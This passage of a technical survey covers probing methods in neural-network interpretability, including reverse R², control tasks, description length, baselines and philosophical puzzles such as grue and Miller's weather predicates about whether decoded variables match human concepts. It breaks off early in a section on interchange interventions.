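The same measures give mixed results for real image networks. Kutluozen and colleagues built SVG-World, a set of drawn scenes in which four people and two animals vary in position. They also used three standard benchmarks and CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with 40 yes/no labels. The table compares DINOv3-B/16, a 768-code network trained on unlabelled images, with random versions of the same architecture.

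| Images | Forward R², trained / random | Reverse R², trained / random | Share of ceiling, trained / random |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVG-World | 0.91 / 0.66 | 0.19 / 0.02 | 0.31 / 0.04 |
| dSprites | 0.42 / 0.16 | 0.09 / 0.61 | 0.11 / 0.74 |
| 3D Shapes | 0.96 / 0.96 | 0.11 / 0.67 | 0.15 / 0.72 |
| MPI3D (realistic renderings) | 0.85 / 0.61 | 0.19 / 0.40 | 0.53 / 0.42 |
| CelebA | 0.39 / 0.07 | 0.17 / 0.07 | 0.28 / 0.07 |

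The *ceiling* in the last column is the highest reverse R² that the representation's variances allow. A linear function of r factors varies along at most r dimensions, so reverse R² cannot exceed the share of variance in the top r principal components. If the components have variances 5, 3, 1 and 1, a single factor can account for at most half of the total variance.

On SVG-World and CelebA, training increases the share of variance that the factors explain. On dSprites and 3D Shapes, the random network has a much higher reverse R² than the trained one, even as a share of the ceiling. These two benchmarks show one object against a plain background, so a few factors account for much of the variation in the pixels. Raw pixels have a reverse R² of 0.84 on 3D Shapes, so a random network that stays close to its input can score highly without learning anything.

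A higher forward score can come with a lower reverse score. From the smallest to the largest DINOv3 model tested on SVG-World, forward R² rose from 0.86 to 0.91 while reverse R² fell from 0.26 to 0.17. The larger models represent the positions more accurately, but the positions account for a smaller share of the variance in their representations.

Reverse R² also depends on how the factors are encoded. For DINOv3 on 3D Shapes, it is 0.56 lower in the trained network than in random ones when each circular factor is given as a sine and a cosine, but 0.08 higher when every factor is given as a single number. The sign of the difference changed with the encoding for two of the six combinations of transformer and benchmark. Kutluozen and colleagues conclude that such a comparison is defined only when the set of factors and its encoding are fully specified.

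### Which changes of coordinates affect reverse R²

Forward R² is unaffected by affine changes to the codes, and reverse R² by affine changes to the factors. Reverse R² therefore stays the same under the rotation from log width and log height to log area and log aspect ratio, which took DCI disentanglement from 1 to 0.

Nonlinear changes to the factors still affect reverse R². Suppose a network stores an angle as its sine and cosine, and all angles are equally common. Reverse R² is 1 if the factors are also the sine and cosine. If the only factor is the angle itself, from −180° to 180°, a linear function of it explains 61% of the variance of the sine and none of the variance of the cosine, so reverse R² is 0.30. Kutluozen and colleagues acknowledge that a factor stored faithfully on a curve gets a low score.

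Reverse R² also changes when someone rescales individual codes. If one code equals z, and a second, unrelated code has the same variance, then

reverse R² = 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5

Multiplying the second code by 10 multiplies its variance by 100, which gives

reverse R² = 1 / (1 + 100) ≈ 0.01

If we instead multiply the first code by 10, reverse R² is 100/101 ≈ 0.99. Forward R² for z is 1 in all three cases. Reverse R² stays the same only under rotations, reflections, shifts and uniform scaling of the codes. Lee and Kondor showed that two networks with identical outputs can differ by any invertible linear map in the last layer. Their reverse R² in that layer can therefore be very different.

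Rescaling every code to variance 1 removes this problem, and for DINOv3 on SVG-World it hardly changed the result (from 0.181 to 0.175). However, mixing the codes can still change the score. Rescaling all the principal components to variance 1 makes reverse R² invariant under affine changes to the codes, but it also turns reverse R² back into a measure of forward decodability. With d codes and k uncorrelated factors of variance 1, reverse R² then equals the sum of the squared canonical correlations divided by d. If a linear probe can recover every factor perfectly, this is k/d, whatever else the network represents. For the 12 positions and 768 codes, the maximum is 0.016. The trained network scored 0.009 and a random one 0.006, compared with 0.181 and 0.019 before the change.

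Testing a probe under new conditions avoids this trade-off. Kutluozen and colleagues drew every SVG-World scene in two styles, trained probes on one style and tested them on the other. For DINOv3, the average correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65, and for the random network from 0.51 to 0.23. They used ridge probes, but an unpenalised probe would make the same predictions after any affine change to the codes, as long as the change was the same for both styles.

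### Is variance a fair measure?

Reverse R² treats the variance of a code as a measure of how much it matters. An experiment in *Representation biases* (2025) casts doubt on this. Researchers trained a small network to output two independent yes/no features of its input. One was a linear function of the input and easy to learn, and the other was highly nonlinear. Both features had the same role in the output, but in the last hidden layer the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one only about 5%.

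*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) warns that many common methods are biased towards high-variance features. Principal components analysis is an obvious example, and an autoencoder trained to minimise squared error also reduces its error most by reconstructing these features. Both can miss a low-variance feature that is important to the network's computation.

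In the simulation by Kutluozen and colleagues, two networks were trained only to output the two factors, and both did so almost perfectly. Only one was trained with weight decay, which raised its reverse R² to 0.99, compared with 0.78 for the other. Reading a factor from a low-variance direction takes large readout weights, so a penalty on those weights favors representations in which the factors have more variance.

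This also suggests that a feature's variance matters when later layers can use only small weights, as with a ridge penalty, or when noise affects all codes equally, because the noise then obscures low-variance features more. Variance would not matter where the scale of the codes is arbitrary.

A low reverse R² therefore shows that the chosen factors do not dominate the variance, which is unsurprising for a network that has to represent many other things. The network may still represent those factors well. Kutluozen and colleagues do not expect general-purpose networks to reach 1, and recommend reporting reverse R² alongside forward R², not in place of it.

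### Control tasks

Other controls keep the forward probe and compare its score with a baseline. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) were concerned that a probe might learn a task by itself. Their main example is part-of-speech tagging, which labels each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb and so on. For the *control task*, they gave each distinct word a random tag and used that tag wherever the word appeared. These tags have no pattern, so a probe can succeed only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. *Selectivity* is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

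They tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, an early language model:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are equally accurate on the real tags, but the large neural network could have reached that accuracy mostly by memorising words. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe is more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it is more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, which helps the probe on both the real tagging task and the control task.

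*Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the idea that accuracy on random tags depends only on the probe. It tested a probe that works through a prompt to the language model. The probe was 74% accurate on random tags, only 20 points below its accuracy on real ones. This was the lowest selectivity of any probe tested, although another test had suggested that this probe was the least able to learn a task by itself. Random tags are easier to learn from a representation that identifies words clearly, so low selectivity can be due to the representation as well as the probe.

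A control task also guards only against the shortcut it was designed for. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether a hidden state from a language model's step-by-step reasoning will help when inserted into another run ("patching"). States from early in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. One control therefore gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position. The probes did better than the second control in all 50 cases, so position alone cannot explain their scores.

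### Description length

Two probes can reach the same accuracy with very different amounts of effort. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure this effort in bits. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the representations, but only Alice has the labels and she wants to send them to Bob. The *online code* works as follows:

1. Alice sends the first block of labels without using the representations, at log₂K bits per label for K possible labels.
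2. Both train the same probe on the labels sent so far.
3. Alice uses the probe to compress the next block. A label to which the probe gives probability p costs −log₂p bits.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 until Bob has all the labels.

Suppose there are 100 labels of four kinds, and encoding the first 10 takes 2 bits each. If one probe then gives every remaining label a probability of 0.9, the total is 20 + 90 × 0.152 ≈ 34 bits. If another gives the next 40 labels a probability of only 0.5 and the last 50 a probability of 0.9, the total is 20 + 40 + 7.6 ≈ 68 bits. Both probes reach 0.9, but the second needs more examples to do so.

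A second method, the *variational code*, counts the bits needed to send the probe's weights as well as the labels. The table shows this total for ELMo, with real tags first and random tags second.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real / random | Description length in kilobits, real / random |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% / 96.3% | 163 / 267 |
| 1 | 97.5% / 91.9% | 85 / 470 |
| 2 | 97.3% / 89.4% | 103 / 612 |

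At layer 0, the probe is more accurate on random tags than on real ones, but the real tags still have the shorter description. At layer 1, the accuracies differ by less than six points, while the description lengths differ by more than a factor of five. The online code gave similar results. Voita and Titov also found that description length was more stable than accuracy when they changed the size of the probe.

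Probing results still depend on the coordinates when they are measured by description length. The variational code needs a prior distribution over the probe's weights, and rescaling the representation changes which weights the probe needs, as it does for a ridge probe. Researchers also have to choose the labels in advance. In the Othello network, a probe for colour can eventually learn to compute it from ownership and the player to move, but it would need more bits than a probe for ownership.

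### What the representation adds to a baseline

Researchers often compare a probe's score with the score of a simple baseline, such as a probe given only the word's identity. Subtracting one score from the other can hide information that the representation adds. Suppose the target is the sum of two independent variables a and b with equal variance. The baseline's input contains only a, and the representation contains only b. Each has an R² of 0.5, so the difference is 0, although together they predict the target perfectly.

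Conditional probing avoids this by giving the probe both the baseline and the representation, and measuring the improvement over the baseline alone. In the example, the gain is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) uses this method with usable information instead of R². With vectors that identify the word but not its context as the baseline, parts of speech were accessible at deeper layers than earlier probes had suggested.

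Garg adds an upper limit. The *floor* is the best R² possible from a stated set of simple inputs, and the *ceiling* is the best R² possible from everything the network received. The placement baseline in the Othello table was a floor of this kind. The difference between the two is the *headroom*, and a probe's normalised score is

U = (R² − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

scGPT, a network trained on gene activity measurements from single cells, had a raw R² of 0.81 on one dataset and 0.57 on another. The floors were 0.60 and 0.13, so the network recovered similar shares of the headroom above those floors, 57% and 52%.

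A classifier that sees only text can score nearly as high as a probe. Probes on a chat model predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status with 94–98% accuracy, but a classifier that sees only short strings from the conversation reaches 92–98%. But probes for whether a statement is true were 97% accurate when trained on number comparisons and tested on Spanish–English translations, while the text baseline was at chance.

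### Less information or a worse representation?

Garg's main test uses small transformers that perform a *meta-analysis*, which combines several studies' estimates of the same effect. Each study i reports an estimate and its sampling variance σᵢ². The true effect also varies between studies, with a variance τ² that the network has to infer. The probe's target is log S₁, where

S₁ = Σᵢ 1/(σᵢ² + τ²)

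is the total precision of the studies. The floor uses only the sampling variances, and the ceiling also uses the estimates. Since Garg generated the data from a known formula, both could be computed exactly. The second row of the table is for new data in which sampling noise dominates.

| Data | Probe R² | Floor | Ceiling | U | Conditional gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like the training data | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.58 |
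| Shifted | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.82 | 0.31 |

Raw R² and the conditional gain both fell, but so did the ceiling, because noisier estimates contain less information about τ². The network recovered about the same share of the headroom, so the lower scores alone don't show that its representation got worse. Its predictions did get worse relative to those of an ideal method that knows τ². Its error went from within 3% of that method's error to between 2.1 and 2.6 times as large, although no method without access to τ² could be expected to match the ideal one.

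Headroom would also shrink if the sampling variances were much larger than τ², because the target would barely depend on τ² and the floor would rise towards the ceiling. A probe could then have a high R² even if the network had inferred nothing about τ².

Garg chose log S₁ over S₁ because the logarithm reduces the skew of the target from 3.9 to −0.6. This is a sensible statistical reason, since a few very large values of S₁ would otherwise dominate the squared errors. But Garg chose this parametrisation to suit the regression, not because the network is known to use the logarithm.

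Floors and ceilings do not make this choice harmless. Suppose log S is the sum of three independent normal variables with variances 2, 1 and 1. The simple inputs reveal the first, the representation reveals the first two, and the full input reveals all three. For log S, the floor is 0.5, the best possible probe has an R² of 0.75 and the ceiling is 1, so U is 0.5. For S itself, the same calculation gives

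floor = (e² − 1)/(e⁴ − 1) ≈ 0.12

R² = (e³ − 1)/(e⁴ − 1) ≈ 0.36

The ceiling is still 1, so U falls to 0.27. The representation contains the same information, but even an ideal nonlinear probe yields two different values for how much of the headroom the network has recovered.

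## Does a decodable variable match a human concept?

Suppose a linear probe predicts the width of rectangles from a network's codes, works on new rectangles and does far better than a simple baseline. It is tempting to conclude that the network has the concept of width. That conclusion takes four steps:

1. A probe predicts a variable that people have labelled.
2. So the representation carries information about that variable.
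3. So the network has a feature for it, i.e. a variable that the network's own computation uses.
4. So that feature matches the human concept.

The controls in the previous section test whether a score is due to the representation or to something else, such as the probe's own ability. They provide much less evidence for claims about features and concepts, which need further assumptions.

### Two variables with the same labels

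A probe's score shows that the codes hold information about the labels only if the probe succeeds on new inputs. When it does, the inference is sound, because the probe's log loss puts a lower bound on that information. It is less certain what the labels stand for, since a different variable may have exactly the same values on the probing data.

Suppose every rectangle in the probing data has a height of 2, so its width is half its area. One network has a code for width and another has a code for area, and we train a probe on each. The last rectangle in the table is not in the probing data.

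| Rectangle | Width | Half the area | Prediction from the width code | Prediction from the area code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 wide, 2 high | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 wide, 2 high | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 wide, 2 high | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 wide, 6 high | 3 | 9 | 3 | 9 |

Both probes have an R² of 1 on the probing data, whether the researcher calls the target "width" or "half the area". The researcher can tell the networks apart only by using the taller rectangle.

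Varying the height rules out this alternative but leaves others. For example, a variable could equal the width up to 10, and 20 minus the width above that. If no rectangle in the data is wider than 10, this variable has the same labels as width, so training produces the same probe for both. Testing wider rectangles would rule it out, but a similar variable could differ from width only above 50 or 1,000. A probe therefore shows that the codes contain information about width, or about something that matches width on inputs like those tested.

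### From information to a feature

Neuroscientists face the same problem when they train classifiers on recordings of brain activity. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2019) gave the name *decoder's dictum* to the common assumption that if researchers can decode information from a pattern of neural activity, this is strong evidence that the pattern represents that information. They argue that the dictum is false, because a classifier can pick up information that the brain never uses.

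When a linear classifier can decode information from brain activity, a neuron further along could read it too, because it could compute roughly the same weighted sum, but this doesn't show that any neuron does. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein suggest connecting the decoded pattern to behaviour, for instance by checking whether people respond faster when their brain activity is further from the classifier's boundary.

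In *AI interpretability has the same problems as philosophy of mind*, Goedecke illustrates the objection with his own poor German. He cannot recognise German verbs, but a mind-reader who knows German could combine Goedecke's reactions to various groups of letters to find a pattern in his brain that occurs whenever he sees a verb. The mind-reader would be supplying the knowledge of what a verb is.

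Goedecke acknowledges that researchers limit the power of their probes to avoid this problem, but that may not be enough in his example. Many German verb forms have typical beginnings and endings, so a linear probe could identify many of them from a weighted sum of reactions to letters.

The case for features starts from networks' ability to generalise. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that a network can succeed on new inputs only if it has learned some structure in the data, so there is something inside it to discover. They compare features to subatomic particles, which physicists posited to explain their observations but could not see. On this view, a probe's success suggests that there is a feature, and the evidence for the feature is how well it explains the network's computation.

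Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation faithful to the extent that its intermediate values closely match the network's activations at each layer. This definition needs a rule for comparing the two. For example, an explanation in terms of width might produce the values 1, 2 and 4 where the network has their natural logarithms, 0, 0.69 and 1.39. Whether these match depends on whether the rule allows taking logarithms before comparing.

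They also adopt criteria that Harding proposed in 2023 for deciding when activations in a language model represent a property:

- *Information*: the activations carry information about the property.
- *Use*: the model uses that information to perform its task.
- *Misrepresentation*: the activations can get the property wrong.

A probe tests the first criterion directly, but testing for use requires interventions. To meet the third criterion, an Othello network must be able to represent an opponent's disc as "mine" by mistake and then choose a move that suits that incorrect board. An activation that merely correlated with the property could not be mistaken in this sense.

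Some philosophers set a weaker standard for what counts as real. Goedecke draws on Daniel Dennett's view that beliefs are real because they help us predict what people do, even if no particular part of the brain corresponds to each belief. A feature could likewise be real if it helps predict what a network does. Goedecke adds that people still attribute beliefs to one another, although philosophers haven't settled what beliefs are. But this standard also permits several sets of features. If width and height help predict a network's behaviour, so do area and aspect ratio, since each pair determines the other.

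### Grue

In 1955 the philosopher Nelson Goodman described a problem about prediction that has the same structure as the problem of rival variables. Let t be a future date. Something is *grue* if someone examines it before t and it is green, or if nobody examines it before t and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the evidence equally well. But they imply different colours for emeralds first examined after t. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014) explains, learning from experience requires us to distinguish predicates that we can project onto new cases from those that we cannot.

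Whether "grue" or "green" mentions a date depends on the starting vocabulary. If we start with "green" and "blue", we need a date to define "grue". Now let *bleen* mean blue if examined before t and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would define "green" as grue if examined before t and bleen otherwise, and so would think "green" was the predicate that mentions a date.

If a researcher labels a set of images before t, the labels for "green" and "grue" are identical, and so are the probes trained on them. Scores on those images therefore can't show which of the two concepts a probe matches.

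The Othello labels have the same structure as Goodman's predicates. Let s be +1 for green and −1 for blue, and let p be +1 before t and −1 afterwards. Then sp is +1 for grue and −1 for bleen, just as multiplying a disc's colour by the player to move gives mine or yours. A clumsy definition is weak evidence that a variable is unnatural. "Mine" sounds as contrived as "grue" when defined by colour and turn, but the network stored it linearly and Othello players use it all the time.

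The Othello data include both players' turns, so researchers can use a probe to distinguish colour from ownership, whereas data collected before t contain only one value of p. Interpretability researchers have an advantage over gemmologists because they can often make inputs unlike any in the original data instead of waiting for them, but they still have to think of the rival variable first.

### Hot, rainy and Minnesotan

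David Miller argued in 1974 that even how close a theory is to the truth depends on which predicates count as basic. Suppose the weather is in fact hot, rainy and windy, and we measure a forecast's distance from the truth by counting its errors. Miller introduced two new conditions:

- The weather is *Minnesotan* if it is either both hot and rainy or neither.
- The weather is *Arizonan* if it is either both hot and windy or neither.

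The true weather is therefore hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan. The table gives three forecasts in both vocabularies, using translations from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's discussion of truthlikeness.

| Forecast | Errors | The same forecast in the new vocabulary | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not hot, rainy, windy | 1 | Not hot, not Minnesotan, not Arizonan | 3 |
| Not hot, not rainy, windy | 2 | Not hot, Minnesotan, not Arizonan | 2 |
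| Not hot, not rainy, not windy | 3 | Not hot, Minnesotan, Arizonan | 1 |

The best forecast in one vocabulary is the worst in the other. There is no logical reason to prefer the original vocabulary, because its terms can also be defined using the new ones. For example, the weather is rainy exactly when it is both hot and Minnesotan or neither.

Miller's example also applies to probes. If each condition is +1 when it holds and −1 when it does not, Minnesotan is the product of hot and rainy, and Arizonan is the product of hot and windy. Suppose hot, rainy and windy are independent and each holds half the time, and a network has one code for each. Linear R² is then 1 for hot, rainy and windy, but 0 for Minnesotan and Arizonan. If the network instead had one code each for hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan, linear R² would be 1 for those three and 0 for rainy and windy.

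DCI scores also change. With flexible probes that use both relevant codes equally, the first network has D = C = 1 for the original conditions, but D ≈ 0.37 and C ≈ 0.58 for the new ones.

In *Conceptual Dependence of Verisimilitude*, Raclavský rejects Miller's demand that closeness to the truth should not change under translation. He imagines two people estimating an object's distance, one in metres and the other in yards. To compare their estimates, we convert them to the same unit, and we don't expect the numbers to stay the same when we do. Raclavský says we should likewise choose one set of basic conditions before comparing theories.

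The analogy supports stating which vocabulary a score uses, but it fails on the main question, which is whether the better estimate stays better. Converting metres to yards is a rescaling, in the terms of the first section. It multiplies every error by the same number, so the order of the estimates doesn't change. Miller's translation is not even affine, and it reverses the order.

Pavel Tichý gave a more radical reply in 1978, denying that the two vocabularies describe the same possibilities. In each vocabulary, we can picture the eight kinds of weather as the corners of a cube, where neighbouring corners differ in one condition. The true weather and the first forecast are neighbours on the original vocabulary's cube but opposite corners on the new one's. If a possibility's identity depends on its neighbours, the translations in the table are not equivalent.

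This reply avoids the contradiction but has serious drawbacks. As the encyclopedia points out, two groups of forecasters could respond to the same evidence, and one would be close to the truth while the other was far from it. For rectangles, the reply would also imply that "4 wide and 1 high" and "area 4 and aspect ratio 4" describe different possibilities, which is hard to believe.

### Natural properties, habits and relations

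Many philosophers accept the translation but hold that some predicates are better than others. David Lewis distinguished *natural* properties, which reflect real similarities between things, from "gerrymandered" ones such as being grue. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties*, people who use the term this way think naturalness is objective. On their view, one property would still be more natural than another if our interests had been different or if intelligent life had never existed. Many other philosophers consider the idea too unclear to be useful.

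If some properties are natural, we still need a way to find them. The two forecasts differ only on rain, but learning that it is rainy favours the first only if rain counts as a basic condition. In the new vocabulary, the second forecast has fewer errors if the weather is hot, rainy and windy. David Armstrong answered that we will learn from mature science which properties are genuine, and participation in causal relations might be one sign.

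Lewis's account of natural properties helps little with probes. The basic properties of physics probably don't include the width of a drawn rectangle or the ownership of an Othello disc. Lewis allowed for degrees of naturalness, which depend on how complicated it is to define a property in terms of the most natural ones. That might rule out grue, but width, height, area and aspect ratio all have short definitions.

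Goodman's own solution was *entrenchment*. People have used "green" successfully in many past predictions and have hardly ever used "grue", so we should project "green". *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory* (2022) argues that this is also inadequate. Entrenchment does at least give us a reason to expect some overlap between a language model's variables and ours. The model learns from text in which people use "green" constantly, so a feature for green helps it predict the next word. That reason does not apply to a network trained only on lists of Othello moves.

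Another approach avoids human labels and identifies a concept by its relations to other things. In Hänni's description, a score for truth should change sign when a statement is negated, and either the statement or its negation should score close to the maximum. Burns and colleagues searched language models for a direction with these properties and found one that correlated well with whether statements were true.

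Both conditions also hold for rival variables, such as falsehood, or "what a certain party believes" if the party has a firm opinion on every statement. Hänni notes a similar problem with searching for a model's preferences by their logical properties, since the expected value of any quantity would have these properties too. Hänni suggests searching only among features that the network has learned. But nobody yet has a reliable method for listing those features, and deciding what counts as one was the original problem.

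### Conceptual spaces

Peter Gärdenfors (2000) proposed a geometric criterion for natural properties. He represents things as points in a space whose dimensions are qualities such as hue, saturation and brightness, so that similar things are close together. A natural property is a *convex* region of this space, meaning that everything between any two points in the region is also in it. Hernández Conde describes this as the central criterion but disputes it in *A case against convexity in conceptual spaces*.

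Green is convex, since any shade between two greens is also green. Grue is not convex if we add time as a dimension, because its region jumps from green to blue at time t. Convexity would also make words easier to learn, because someone who has seen two examples of a property could safely apply the word to everything in between.

However, convexity depends on the choice of coordinates. On Miller's original cube, the Minnesotan region contains "hot and rainy" and "not hot and not rainy" but not the points between them, such as "hot and not rainy", so it is not convex, while the rainy region is. On the new cube, the Minnesotan region is convex and the rainy region is not.

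Two rectangles show the same effect in a continuous space. One is 1 wide and 4 high, and the other is 4 wide and 1 high. If the coordinates are width and height, the point halfway between them is a square with sides of 2.5. If the coordinates are log width and log height, it is a square with sides of 2.

| Property | Width and height | Log width and log height |
|---|---|---|
| Area at most 4 | Not convex: the halfway square has area 6.25 | Convex |
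| Perimeter at least 10 | Convex | Not convex: the halfway square has perimeter 8 |

Both original rectangles have both properties. Which property counts as natural depends on whether we take logarithms first.

Affine changes preserve convexity because they turn straight lines into straight lines. They are also the changes that leave the best linear probe's score the same. A linear classifier with two classes always divides the codes into two convex regions, so its success shows that the network has arranged the examples so that a flat boundary can separate them, but not that the property is convex in the space a person would use.

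People's judgements of similarity could help to choose that space. For example, we could ask people whether a rectangle 3 units wide is more like one of the same height that is 1 unit wide or one that is 8 units wide. The width of 3 is closer to 1 on an ordinary scale but closer to 8 on a logarithmic scale, because 8/3 is less than 3/1. *Multidimensional scaling* combines many such judgements by placing more similar items closer together. We could then check whether the network's codes put the same items close together.

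Such a test could distinguish width from log width. If it uses straight-line distances, it cannot distinguish log width and log height from log area and log aspect ratio, because rotating the axes and scaling them equally leaves the order of the distances unchanged. The network's distances also depend on the scale of its codes, which an affine change can alter without changing what a linear probe can decode.

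### Matching a machine's variables to a person's

To define "match", we have to decide which differences between a feature and a concept we can ignore. Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, base their definition on whether a person could transfer the names of their own concepts to the machine's variables. They imagine someone with a knob for each concept and a display of the machine's variables. If turning the "width" knob changes one variable in a way the person can understand, the person can call that variable "width".

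They define *alignment* by two conditions:

- Each machine variable depends on only one human concept, apart from independent noise. It stays the same when the other concepts change.
- On average over the noise, the variable always rises or always falls as its concept increases.

Marconato and colleagues prove that the first condition is equivalent to a causal definition of disentanglement. They add the second because a disentangled variable can still be unintelligible. Suppose a network encodes widths 1, 2, 3 and 4 as 3, 1, 4 and 2. The code depends only on width, and the width can be recovered exactly from it, but the code falls, rises and falls again as width increases.

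The second condition matters for codes that jump or repeat values, and for concepts that come in separate steps.

Alignment allows a machine to represent width by its logarithm, or to store temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit. It doesn't allow the machine to represent width and height by area and aspect ratio, or hue by a sine and a cosine. Marconato and colleagues also define *block-wise alignment* to cover such cases by comparing groups of variables. A group of machine variables can mix the concepts in its corresponding group, as long as the mapping is invertible and a person can follow it.

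| Human concepts | Machine variables | Aligned? | Block-wise aligned? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width, height | Log height, log width | Yes | Yes |
| Hue | Sine and cosine of hue | No | Yes, if the person can follow the mapping |
| Width, height | Area, aspect ratio | No | Yes, if they form one group and the person can follow the mapping |
| Nose shape, sky colour | Two mixtures of both | No | Probably not |

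People would struggle to understand a variable that combined the shape of a nose with the colour of the sky, even if the mapping were invertible. Marconato and colleagues accept a rotation and shift of an object's position, but doubt that people could follow a more complicated curved mapping, and suggest testing this with user studies. The block-wise definition has no fixed equivalence class because it depends on what a particular person can understand.

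The answer also depends on whose concepts we use. A doctor may need the concept "intraepithelial", while a patient may find it meaningless. Human concepts can also differ from the factors that produced the data. Most people judge an apple's ripeness by its redness without knowing about the biological processes that caused it. A variable could therefore match a benchmark's factors perfectly and still not match anyone's concepts.

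A probe tests only part of this definition. Alignment requires the variable to contain nothing about other concepts, but a probe for width can have an R² of 1 even if the same codes also contain height and colour. Marconato and colleagues connect this to *concept leakage*, in which variables meant for some concepts also carry information about others. In one experiment they describe, researchers trained a network to encode the shape and size of a figure that always appeared in the centre of the image. When the figure later appeared near one of two opposite corners, a classifier could tell which corner from the shape and size variables.

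They measure leakage by how much the variables improve the best prediction of a label that should depend only on the excluded concepts. They claim that zero leakage means the variables contain no information about those concepts, but this reverses an inequality. The variables are related to the label only through the excluded concepts, so they can contain less information about the label than about those concepts, but not more. For example, suppose the label depends only on horizontal position, vertical position is independent of it, and the shape variable encodes vertical position. Leakage for this label is zero, even though the shape variable contains information about position. Testing for leakage therefore requires labels that cover every concept one wants to exclude.

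### Do different systems settle on the same variables?

If people and many kinds of network independently arrived at the same variables, the choice of variables would look less arbitrary. The AI safety researcher John Wentworth proposed the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, which predicts such convergence. *Abstractions are not Natural*, an essay critical of the hypothesis, describes natural abstractions as compact summaries of the information needed for prediction that a wide variety of cognitive systems should converge on.

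*Natural Abstractions* explains the reasoning with a rotating gear. Different observers may track its speed, mass or temperature, but none of them tracks the motion of one particular atom. Wentworth attributes this to redundancy, since an observer can estimate the gear's speed from any small patch of it but can't infer an atom's motion from far away.

*Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics* adds an argument from the fact that children often learn a word from a handful of examples, and sometimes from just one. Five yes-or-no examples can distinguish at most 2⁵ = 32 possible meanings, while the number of ways to classify even small images is astronomical. Children must therefore start with a short list of candidates, which presumably includes green and not grue. This is good evidence that people share a set of variables, but it doesn't show that neural networks share it.

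Evidence that different networks learn similar representations is mixed, according to Erik and colleagues. Different image networks often contain similar circuits and learn to classify examples in a similar order. But some features appear in only one network, and separate training runs of the language model BERT generalise differently. Networks trained on the same mathematical task have also learned different representations, even with the same architecture and data order. The evidence from biology is also mixed. Fruit flies, pigeons, turtles and macaques all have neurons that respond to lines at particular angles, but these neurons are arranged in a pinwheel pattern in only some animals.

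Erik and colleagues also object that the theory itself depends on a choice of variables. Suppose two particles on a line are either both near +5 or both near −5, with equal probability, and each position has an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 1. We can tell which case we are in from either particle's position alone, so this information is redundant. The correlation between the positions is 25/26 ≈ 0.96. But physicists often describe two particles by their centre of mass and the signed distance between them. These two variables are independent, so the redundancy disappears. Erik and colleagues see no clear reason to call either description the right one.

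*Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics* accepts that the division into parts matters, and assumes that different minds agree about which things are close together in space and time. Those minds would then divide the world into the same local parts, and it wouldn't matter how each mind described a single part. Their descriptions of a part could differ by any invertible change, but could not mix in other parts. The centre of mass of two distant particles, for example, would not count as a part. The assumption is plausible for animals and robots, but less obviously for a network that receives only text or lists of moves.

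The post also reports a small numerical check. A program sorted about 150 iris flowers into groups using four measurements, and then did so again from a different starting point. The group labels from one run had an entropy of 1.57 bits, and knowing the labels from the other run reduced this to 0.22 bits, so the runs largely agreed. But both runs used the same algorithm, flowers and measurements, so this is far from showing that different minds would agree. The post acknowledges that it assumes shared measurements and that this assumption would need a separate argument.

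Even if the hypothesis is true, it might not favor one description of a rectangle over another. Erik and colleagues point out that the theorems define the redundant information as a whole, without dividing it into separate concepts. A mixture of the gear's speed and temperature is as redundant as either one alone. Likewise, many parts of an image may reveal a rectangle's dimensions, but width and height contain the same information as area and aspect ratio. The theory could explain why a network keeps track of a rectangle's dimensions and ignores the noise in single pixels, without predicting which pair of variables it will use.

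The Othello networks are a small example of convergence, since two groups trained them separately and both networks stored ownership linearly. People can easily understand this variable, but the first researchers had labelled a different one.

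## Do interventions settle which variables a network uses?

A probe cannot show that a network uses a variable, so researchers also change the supposed feature inside the network and check whether the output changes as it should if the network uses the variable. They did this when they edited the network's representation of the Othello board. Such an intervention requires a rule for which part of the representation to change, and that rule again depends on the choice of coordinates.

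### Interchange interventions

An *interchange intervention* uses two inputs, called the base and the source. The researcher runs the network on both, replaces part of the base's representation with the same part of the source's, and lets the network finish its computation. If the network works like a certain algorithm, its output should match the algorithm's output after the same swap.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give the example of a tiny network that computes "p and q", where p and q are each 0 or 1. Its codes are

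c₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q

c₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

and it answers "true" if c₁ + c₂ is above 1.8. Suppose the base is p = 0, q = 1 and the source is p = 1, q = 1. Giving the base the source's value of p should change the answer to "true". But if we replace c₁, the sum is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, and the network still answers "false".
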